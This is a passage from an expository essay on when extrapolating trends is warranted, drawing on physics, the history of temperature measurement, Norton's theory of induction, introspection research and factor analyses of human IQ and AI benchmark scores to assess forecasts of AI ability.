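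The lithium story was easy to believe because physicists did revise their estimate of the reaction's strength more than sixfold between March and July 1954. The episode shows how hard a failed extrapolation is to diagnose, even afterwards. Energy is on a ratio scale and the designers had a detailed theory, yet they were wrong by a factor of more than two. They were also calculating for a new kind of bomb, since the first American hydrogen bomb, two years earlier, had used liquid fuel.

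### How a physicist knows where a law stops

Energy of motion offers a cleaner example, because the old formula and its replacement are both simple. In Newton's physics, a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In Einstein's special relativity it has

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × mc²,

where c is the speed of light. The table gives both energies as multiples of mc².

| Speed | Newton | Einstein | Newton's figure is too low by |
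|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 0.00005000 | 0.00005000 | 0.0075% |
| 10% | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

Suppose experimenters test Newton's formula for kinetic energy at speeds up to a tenth of light speed, with instruments accurate to 1%. The formula passes every test, but if they then extend it to nine tenths of light speed, the true energy is 3.2 times what it predicts.

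A physicist who knows relativity can use v/c to calculate the error in Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², before anyone does the experiment. At low speeds, Einstein's formula is nearly ½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c²), so for the fastest spacecraft, at about 190 kilometres a second, the error is three parts in ten million. Other laws have similar ratios. For the light in an oven, the ratio is the energy of one packet of light divided by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the oven's temperature. For gravity, it is GM/rc², where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is the distance from the Sun. This ratio is about 50 times larger for Mercury than for Uranus.

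But these ratios come from the theories that replaced the old laws. A physicist in 1850 had a fairly good value for the speed of light but no reason to think it mattered to the energy of a cannonball. The size of Planck's packets depends on a constant that was unknown before 1900. Physicists today therefore have an advantage over AI forecasters, because they know where the old laws stop working, but Le Verrier did not have that advantage.

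For language models, one candidate for such a ratio is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens of distinct, useful text that exist. Above 1, training has to repeat some text, and a law fitted to fresh text may no longer apply. Another is the share of the loss that training can still remove. When it is near zero, the model's predictions can barely improve. Both ratios are reasonable warnings about loss, although people disagree about which text is useful, and estimates of how much loss training can remove are uncertain.

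Neither ratio shows when better prediction will stop producing better mathematics or better plans. A ratio for ability might compare a new task with the tasks in a system's training, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how far apart two tasks are. The relevant constant may also be one that nobody has thought of yet, as Planck's once was. Until researchers find a ratio that lets them predict a breakdown, they can only look for early signs of it in the data. Those signs can be faint, as the small error in Newton's formula at a tenth of light speed shows.

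### How temperature became a quantity

Defenders' best precedent is temperature, which people could also only feel at first. Sherry's *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* traces how temperature became a quantity, to clarify the argument about mental attributes. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives a fuller history.

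Touch is a poor guide to temperature. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in iced water and cool to one that has been in hot water. In the early 17th century, experimenters began to use thermoscopes, tubes in which trapped air or a liquid expands as it warms. A thermoscope shows only which of two things is hotter. It agreed with touch often enough that people came to trust it over their own hands in cases like the lukewarm water.

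To assign numbers to temperatures, instrument makers needed fixed points, which were temperatures that anyone could reproduce. They tried blood heat and the melting point of butter. Even boiling water was less reliable than they had hoped, because its temperature varied with the vessel and the amount of dissolved air. In the 1770s, a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead.

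Marking the temperatures between the fixed points was harder. If thermometers are marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divided evenly in between, their readings depend on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. To find out which, an experimenter would already have to know the true temperature, which the thermometer was meant to measure.

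In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity, without assuming any theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he relied on air thermometers. Regnault's test can rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it can't prove that a type that passes is accurate.

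William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines. An ideal heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to a cold body. The ratio of heat taken in to heat released is the same for every ideal engine working between those two bodies, whatever its materials. Thomson defined the ratio of the bodies' temperatures to be equal to this ratio. An ideal engine that takes in 373 joules at the boiling point of water releases 273 joules at the freezing point and does 100 joules of work. The absolute temperatures of boiling and freezing water are therefore in the ratio 373 to 273, which no longer depends on how mercury or air expands. Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases differ from ideal ones, so that experimenters could correct an air thermometer to the new scale.

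Thomson gave the phrase "twice as hot" a meaning around 1850. A sceptic in 1700 could have argued that it would never have one, because heat was a sensation with many causes and no unit. The history of thermometry is also a reply to critics who require a scale before anyone may study an attribute, because each stage depended on imperfect instruments from the stage before.

But temperature had advantages that intelligence so far lacks. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, and two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. Bodies therefore have the same temperature order whichever thermometer we use. The ranking of two AI systems can reverse when the task changes, and no process like heat flow settles which is more intelligent. Intelligence also lacks a law, like the one for Thomson's engine, by which its amount determines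 the amount of something else that we can measure independently.

Progress on temperature also required splitting an everyday idea in two. In the 18th century Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs as much heat as would bring the same weight of water from 0 to 80 °C, yet gets no warmer. Heat and temperature therefore had to be different quantities. A science of intelligence might similarly end up with several quantities, none of which is quite what people now mean by "intelligence". Some attributes that can be ordered still have no single scale. Hardness, for example, has several, which measure different kinds of resistance to damage.

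### Norton's material theory of induction

Chang's history and the failed extrapolations both suggest that the shape of a curve is a poor guide to whether one may extend it. The philosopher John Norton has a general theory of why. In "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003), he compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

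The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures, which melt at different temperatures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject make an inductive inference good, rather than a universal rule of the form "some A are B, so all A are B". The inference is justified only as far as those facts are true.

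On this view, Taylor could extend his curve because, and only while, the blast was much stronger than the surrounding air pressure. Similarly, Newton's law was accurate enough for Le Verrier's argument about the orbit of Uranus but not for his argument about Mercury's. The theory also makes Pinker's complaint more precise. A regularity found in some minds may hold for all of them if "intelligence" is a name like "bismuth", but it may depend on the mixture if "intelligence" is a name like "wax".

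Critics of Norton object that his theory only moves the problem. We know that samples of an element share their properties because we have examined many elements, and that is another induction. That induction needs another fact to license it, and we know that fact only through a further induction. Either the chain never ends, or it rests on a universal rule of the kind Norton rejects.

Norton replies, most fully in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), that facts across many subjects support each other like the stones of an arch, so no fact has to come first. Chemists use what they know about elements to infer melting points, and they use melting points to identify elements. This doesn't refute someone who doubts all induction at once, and beliefs can support each other and still be false. But a forecaster doesn't have to resolve those doubts, because people who disagree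 about AI progress agree about a great many facts and can ask which of them support a particular projection.

A more practical difficulty is that people have sometimes extrapolated successfully without knowing why. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that four wavelengths of light from hydrogen fit the formula

364.56 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres,

with n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. For n = 7 it gives 397.0 nanometres, and Balmer then learned that others had already measured a line there. The formula went on working for further lines, though nobody could explain it until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. A defender of AI scaling laws might reasonably hope that they are like this.

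They might instead be like Bode's law, an 18th-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives roughly the distances of the planets then known, in multiples of the Earth's distance, except that no known planet was at 2.8. Astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6, and later the asteroid Ceres at 2.8. The rule's next number after 19.6 is 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1.

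Both rules fitted simple numbers to a few observations and made successful predictions without a mechanism behind them. Norton could say that chemists already knew hydrogen gives off the same wavelengths everywhere, so there was some law of hydrogen to find, while nothing astronomers knew required a rule for the spacing of planets. This seems right, but it would have been much harder to say in 1885. A run of successful predictions is evidence that a pattern will continue, but the evidence is weaker when nobody can explain why the pattern holds.

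### When extrapolation is warranted

The physics cases and Norton's theory suggest five conditions:

1. **The quantities keep their meaning.** They mean the same thing in the old range and the new one, and their scale supports the forecast. "Twice as good" needs a ratio scale, but "better" needs only an order.
2. **The relation has passed tests that it could have failed.** Taylor published his formula within the government before the explosion, and its photographs could have contradicted it.
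3. **Known facts explain the relation and still hold in the new range.** These facts have to come from somewhere other than the curve itself.
4. **The forecaster knows what would end the regime and how close it is.** For kinetic energy, v/c provides this knowledge.
5. **Errors don't grow too large for the question.** A radius that is wrong by 8% is good enough to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but not to tell 18 kilotons from 26.

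An extrapolation can come true without meeting all five conditions, as Balmer's did, but then the forecaster had less reason to expect it. Physicists who meet most of the conditions can still be wrong, because they may be mistaken about the third or the fourth. Le Verrier, for example, wrongly thought he knew the relevant facts about gravity near the Sun.

The simple contrast between physics and intelligence is right about the first condition for general intelligence, which has no agreed unit and perhaps no single order. It is also right about the fourth, since nobody has a ratio that shows where growth in ability will stop. It is only half right about the third, because researchers have partial explanations of why loss falls as models grow, but much weaker ones of why abilities improve as loss falls.

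It is a mistake to treat the subject as the deciding factor in this contrast. A language model's loss meets the first condition, and at least one forecast of it has passed a serious test. Over a modest range, extrapolating that loss may therefore be better supported than Le Verrier's search for Vulcan was.

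## What introspection can and cannot tell us about thinking

Introspection, or reporting on one's own mental processes by attending to them, may be where people get the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. A mathematician sees the answer to a problem at once on some mornings and gets nowhere on others, and it feels to her as though a single faculty is working well or badly. She may then suppose that Einstein had much more of this faculty than other people, and that a superintelligence would have more still. But feelings can mislead us about their causes, and people may know much less about how they think than they believe.

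### From how thinking feels to what intelligence is

Pinker comes close to this argument. In a message that Aaronson published below Pinker's July 2022 essay, Pinker called superintelligence "a projection of our own unconstrained imagination". As in his comparison with superpowers, he blames imagination, but he doesn't trace the mistake to how thinking feels from the inside.

*The Flatland Fallacy* comes closer. Its title refers to Edwin Abbott's novel about a square who believes his two-dimensional world is the whole universe. The paper argues that psychologists favour theories of the mind with too few dimensions, partly because simple explanations make people feel they have understood something complex. It also attributes this preference to the limits of human cognition, traditional experimental methods and the difficulty of communicating complicated ideas. But it criticises theories in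 psychology, and the feeling it describes is the feeling of understanding an explanation.

A full version of the argument would run as follows:

1. People are mostly aware of the results of their thinking, and much less of the processes that produce them.
2. If the processes are hidden, many different ones can feel like a single ability.
3. Thinking could therefore feel much the same whether intelligence is one thing or many.
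4. So the feeling is no evidence that intelligence is one thing, or that anyone can project it upward.

Psychologists have tested the first step extensively. The second is plausible, but the experiments on the first don't establish it. Even if every step is right, intelligence might still be a quantity. Temperature turned out to be one, even though touch is an unreliable guide to it.

### Explanations that people make up

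Someone asked for their mother's maiden name usually knows it at once, but can't say how they remembered it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take this example from the psychologist George Miller. They argue that people also have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, even though they explain both fluently.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, possibly because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

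In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected this pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. So about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs unprompted. The students instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent, or their mothers using it. Those reasons may have been true for the students who would have said "Tide" anyway, but the students apparently couldn't tell whether they were among them.

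Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from common-sense theories about what usually influences a person. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage changed the reported emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Introspection seems to have given the readers no knowledge of the passage's effect that outsiders lacked.

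These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The effect of position shows up only in the choices of a whole group, so nobody can say whether a particular shopper's explanation was false.

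Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones.

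Participants explained these choices, which they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the substituted face had, so they must have made up the reason after the swap. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so some memory of that choice had evidently survived. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not that they usually do so when nobody has tricked them.

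The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea that people had just chosen, and the tasters detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, tasters detected no more than half.

### Knowing how to use something and knowing how it works

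People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary mechanisms, an effect that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 and called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003) adds that participants were often greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

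The main result has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies (with plans published before data collection) of 607 people. But the usual account, that trying to explain something reveals gaps in your knowledge of that thing, may be wrong or incomplete. Failing to explain one thing may instead make people less confident in their knowledge generally. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to explain one device and then rate their understanding of all six devices again. The ratings also fell for the devices they hadn't explained. In later experiments, which included a comparison group that explained nothing, people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

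Some of the illusion may also come from language. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. People may rate their understanding highly because they know how to use a device, then lower the rating when they realise the question was about its parts.

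None of these studies asked people to explain their own intelligence, but it is reasonable to infer that the findings apply to it, because everyone has a lifetime's practice at using a mind. A person who can solve equations, plan a journey and follow an argument may easily mistake that ability for knowledge of how minds work, just as people who can use a zipper think they know how it works.

### What people can report accurately

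*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), published three years after Nisbett and Wilson's paper, is the strongest defence of verbal reports. It compares reports to the readings of an instrument. A psychologist who collects reports needs a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of how the balance works.

Their theory is that people can report whatever they are attending to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 24 by 17 while thinking aloud might say that ten 24s are 240, that seven 24s are 168, and that the total is 408. An experimenter can rely on that report because each number passed through the person's attention. The same person can't say how they knew that seven fours are 28, because that result came straight from memory with no steps to observe. If the experimenter waits an hour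 and asks how the person generally does multiplication, the person may have forgotten the steps and will probably fill the gaps with guesses.

The evidence for the accuracy of reports made on the spot is impressive. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people said where they would put a card and then put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave matched what they did on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

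Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson asked questions that memory couldn't answer. Some came too late, some were about what a person would have done in other circumstances, and some required a comparison with people in another group. In the stocking study, for example, the effect of position appears only when someone counts the choices of many shoppers, and no shopper had that count in mind. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, which is different from observing the decision as they made it. A shopper might accurately report comparing the sheen of two pairs without knowing why the second one looked better.

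Later experiments have narrowed the sceptical claim further. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, and correlated the two sets for each person. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

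About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With such people excluded, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices and were paid for accuracy, so participants weren't just inferring their answers from their own behaviour. A group of decision scientists had expected participants to do worse.

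Participants knew less about how they combined the attributes. People often use shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, and those who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who didn't. But the statistical link between reported and actual shortcuts was only about 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for weights. Shortcuts may be harder to infer from choices, which would weaken the link. Still, the difference is what one would expect if people know what matters to them better than they know how they turn it into a decision.

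Carlson (2023) found similar results for social motives. People's reports of how much they cared about others matched their behaviour well, although those who fell short of their own standards tended to distort their reports. *Introspection illusion*, an encyclopedia article, notes that Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

The claim that people are strangers to their own minds is therefore too strong, but the argument about intelligence doesn't need it. Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people can report what they are attending to, their plans and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon also say that the steps of immediate recognition don't enter short-term memory, and that people report a process less fully once practice has made it automatic. In one study they cite, students who practised a memorised list ten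 more times were less likely to report the linking words that had helped them learn it.

If Einstein found his shortcuts to good theories by recognising promising ideas, as a chess master recognises a promising move, then his most important skill was the one he was least able to describe.

### Doubts about experience itself

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, arguing in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008) that people make serious mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. For example, many people believe they see a wide area clearly, but if they look straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is almost in front of them. Schwitzgebel also points out that people disagree about whether thinking has any feel of its own, apart from the images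 and inner speech that accompany it.

Early psychologists disagreed about whether thinking always involves images or sensations. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, reported that his thoughts always came with them, while researchers in Würzburg reported thoughts without any. Neither side could inspect the other's experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* recounts that such debates became a standoff between one person's introspection and another's, and that psychologists had abandoned introspection as their main method by the 1920s.

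Ericsson and Simon's defence largely avoids Schwitzgebel's objection. They treat what people say as behaviour for a theory to explain, without assuming that it describes the mind accurately. If someone says where they plan to put a card, researchers can check where it goes. They can't similarly check the feeling that one's insights come from a single power, because that feeling doesn't predict any particular action. Researchers therefore have the least reason to trust the kind of report that would support a picture of intelligence as one faculty.

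### What feels hard and what is hard

The history of AI suggests that introspection doesn't reveal how thinking works, or even which abilities need the most computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so humans do these things well and without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it yet.

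Moravec's observation is easy to overstate. Some things are easy for both people and computers, and others are hard for both.

| | Feels easy to people | Feels hard to people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for a computer in 1988 | Saying which of two numbers is larger | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers |
| Hard for a computer in 1988 | Recognising a cup on a cluttered table | Discovering a new law of physics |

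Moravec drew attention to two of these four combinations, recognising the cup and multiplying the numbers. Since all four occur, the effort people feel is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine, but we can't simply assume the opposite either. Difficulty for machines also depends on how engineers build them. Writing rules for recognising a cup was very hard, but in the 2010s programs trained on large collections of labelled photographs learned to recognise objects.

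Pinker's example is driving, which seemed to him a simple problem, with a clear goal and only three ways of controlling the car. He told Aaronson that he would have expected machines to surpass human drivers years earlier. In 2022 he thought this was still years or even decades away. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already close to human safety, and companies have since put driverless taxis on the streets of several American cities. Pinker's first guess relied on how simple driving looks to someone who can already do it and doesn't notice the work of telling a shadow from a pothole.

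Engineers ran into the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement using several hundred rules of the form "if this, then that". One of them, Stanford's MYCIN, recommended treatments for blood infections. The engineers interviewed specialists to get the rules, and found this slow and frustrating. A doctor would state a rule from a textbook, then reach a different conclusion about an actual patient and be unable to say why. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the work at Stanford, described acquiring knowledge from experts as the field's bottleneck.

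Ericsson and Simon's theory explains the trouble well. After a specialist has made the same kind of judgement thousands of times, much of the process has become automatic and no longer passes through attention. An interviewer who asks for general rules is also asking for a summary the specialist may never have made.

An experiment from the 1970s that Ericsson and Simon describe shows that a stated rule can leave out some of what a person knows. People learned to sort items into categories and wrote down their rules, in about eight words on average. A week later, they sorted the items again using their own written rules, and strangers to the experiment sorted them using the same rules. The learners' second sorting agreed more with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one. During the experiment, the learners had known something that they didn't write down and had lost a week later.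 The loss was small, since all the sortings agreed fairly well, but the categories were also far simpler than a medical diagnosis.

Engineers made more progress by asking experts about particular cases, especially ones that the program had got wrong. They also found that they could sometimes do without the expert's rules. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from interviewing a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from examples of diagnosed plants. The program's rules were right more often. Experts evidently found it easier to give correct answers than to explain how they reached them.

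### The argument in both directions

Doubts about introspection most weaken projections based on what genius feels or seems like. Most people can picture a mind far above von Neumann's only by imagining more of their own experience of understanding something quickly. That experience gives no reason to think there is a mechanism that could be scaled up to produce such a mind.

The limits of introspection are a much weaker objection to Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, because a copied brain would work even if no one, including Einstein, could say where its insights came from.

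Pinker's complaint that AI doesn't think in physical pictures and equations as Einstein did is more vulnerable than the critics' other arguments. Einstein's notebooks show the equations, but the main evidence for the pictures is what he said about himself. His most famous report, of imagining at 16 that he was chasing a beam of light, appears in an autobiographical essay he wrote about fifty years later. By Ericsson and Simon's standards, this is a weak kind of report. Even if it is accurate, it covers only what Einstein was aware of, and the work that led him to relativity may have happened outside his awareness.

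The same difficulty affects the claim that machines only manipulate symbols or predict words, whereas people really understand. Engineers can support the part about machines by examining how the machines work, but people often support the part about themselves by noticing that they feel they understand. That feeling can be mistaken, as it was for Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who felt that they understood zippers. The absence of a feeling like ours isn't good evidence that a machine doesn't understand an idea, but failure to apply the idea to a new case is, for machines and people alike.

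The studies of stockings and swapped photographs don't refute the claim that a machine has no conscious experiences, because that claim isn't about how thinking works. But it also implies little about what the machine can do, so a forecast of the machine's abilities could be correct whether or not it feels anything.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts can't state their rules because, for the most part, they aren't following any, and that programs built from stated rules would therefore fall short of the experts. This was a good criticism of expert systems, but it doesn't apply to all machines, because some can acquire skills that people can't put into words. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to recognize strong positions in Go without anyone explaining what they look like.

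If people can't see how their own abilities work, they are in a poor position to predict whether or when a machine will have them.

The argument from introspection neither strengthens nor weakens Pinker's own theory that the mind is a collection of gadgets. He bases that theory on what different problems require and how evolution works, not on a feeling of having many gadgets. Showing that the feeling of having a single faculty is untrustworthy removes a reason to believe his opponents, but it doesn't establish how many gadgets the mind has.

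None of this affects forecasts based on measured performance. A researcher can extend a trend in loss, or in the length of tasks that AI systems complete, without knowing what thinking feels like. But introspection can still influence which tests researchers choose. If they fill a test with Olympiad problems because such problems feel like the height of intelligence, a rising score will show progress on those problems, but that feeling can't show how much progress a machine has made on everything else.

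## Whether test scores measure one quantity, and on what scale

A rising score on Olympiad problems would be evidence of wider progress if skill at such problems tends to go with skill at other intellectual work. It does in people, and psychologists summarise this tendency with the g factor. But someone who wants to extrapolate g, or a similar score for AI, as an amount of intelligence has to show that the different abilities form one attribute and that equal differences in score represent equal differences in that attribute.

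### How psychologists extract g

Researchers have found that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively in nearly every collection of such tests. For example, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, according to *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*.

Psychologists extract g by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Suppose there are ten tests, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.4. The total variance is 10. The best weighted sum counts all the tests equally and accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 of that total, or 46%. In real collections of tests the share is usually between 40% and 60%. Narrower abilities and luck account for the rest, so two people with the same g can be good at different things. *Contra Alexander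 on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* compares IQ to an imaginary "football quotient", which would be a good guide to overall skill at football and a decent one to skill at basketball, even though two players with the same quotient might play very differently.

Constantin asked Pinker why g shouldn't apply beyond the human range. As Aaronson relays her argument, g accounts for much of the variation on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, and something that fundamental might still make sense well above the highest human value, though not "to godlike infinity". Pinker replied that g is irrelevant to AI, that it has no theory behind it, that one can always extract a main component from correlated scores, and that asking for the IQ of AlphaGo makes no sense.

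Pinker is right about IQ numbers. Test makers work out where a person ranks in a sample, then convert the rank to a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means the top 2.3%, and an IQ of 190 would mean about one person in a billion. Among eight billion people, the highest IQ would be around 195. A machine's "IQ of 300" would have no meaning on this scale, because no human rank corresponds to it.

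Constantin could reply that she means the attribute behind the scores. Pinker's account partly supports her, because he thinks g probably reflects the brain's general efficiency, including the speed of neural transmission and the amount of neural tissue. Speed and size are quantities, and a machine can have more of both. But a correlation among humans may not hold far outside the human range, as the comparison of a person's strength with a jackhammer's showed.

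### A common factor without a common cause

Constantin's argument is strongest if g is a single cause that raises all abilities. Correlations between test scores alone can't establish this, because other causal structures produce the same correlations.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson described one such arrangement in 1916. If the mind contains many small, independent mechanisms and each test uses a random 40% of them, the scores on any two tests correlate at about 0.4 because the tests share some mechanisms. The tests in the ten-test example have the same correlation, so a mind made entirely of Pinker's gadgets could produce a g factor that accounts for 46% of the variation.

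Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier. Each ability has its own limit, and growth stops when

ability = its own limit + support from the other abilities.

Suppose there are ten abilities, and each gets support equal to 7% of the sum of the other nine. If every ability's limit without support is 1, every ability ends up at 2.7. If one person's limit for memory is 2 instead, their memory ends up 1.11 higher and each of the other nine abilities 0.18 higher. Across a population in which the ten limits vary independently, any two abilities then correlate at about 0.42, and a single factor accounts for 48% of the variation. Nothing in the model corresponds to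 that factor, which appears only when a psychologist analyses the scores.

If mutualism is correct, there is no faculty called g for an engineer to enlarge. The model still gives little support to critics who say that general improvement makes no sense, because improving one ability in the model improves all the others. A forecaster could project the average of the ten abilities if each had a proper scale, but couldn't assume that the average would mean the same thing in a machine, where the abilities may support each other much less or in different ways.

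### Factor analysis of AI models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that a few components accounted for nearly all the variation in public language models' benchmark scores. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests correlated positively and yielded a general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

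The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's finding of a single factor with that of Burnell and others, who found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can detect only abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists took decades to put together a sufficiently varied set for humans. AI may need a different set, just as children and adults need different tests.

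*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports one large component in models' benchmark scores and a doubtful second one. Even random numbers produce a largest component, so the analysis compared both with components from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than those from random data, and the second was borderline. Models high on the second were good at agentic tasks, in which a system takes many actions towards a goal, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had this profile, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

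One large component might mean only that newer models are better at everything. Suppose that coding and translation scores are unrelated among models released in the same year, that each has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the next generation scores 40 points higher on both. If an analyst pools equal numbers from the two generations, coding and translation correlate at 0.8, even though a model's coding score doesn't predict how well it translates compared with others of its generation. Height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of different ages for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and gives this as part of the reason for some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models do differ.

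The most likely common cause is the scale of training. Companies have trained successive models with more computing power and more data, which improves many skills at once, as one would expect from the scaling laws. If scale explains the factor, then the factor in AI, unlike human g, has a common cause that engineers can measure and increase. But the factor would then be a consequence of how companies happen to build models. A model trained only on chess with the same computing power would be far from the usual pattern, and its abilities would be hard to predict from the factor.

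### Adding people to the comparison

A single ranking works worse when it includes both people and machines. Most people get nearly perfect scores on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. The paper calls them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

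At the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on the scientific axis. On GPQA's hardest questions, the best model got 95%, experts in the relevant field 81%, and skilled non-experts 22%, slightly below chance. On fluid intelligence, the models had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and on agentic tasks they were about level with skilled generalists. Whether AI had overtaken people therefore depended on the axis, which a single index would have hidden. The analysts themselves think the scientific tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do science, so the models' lead there may not mean they are better at science.

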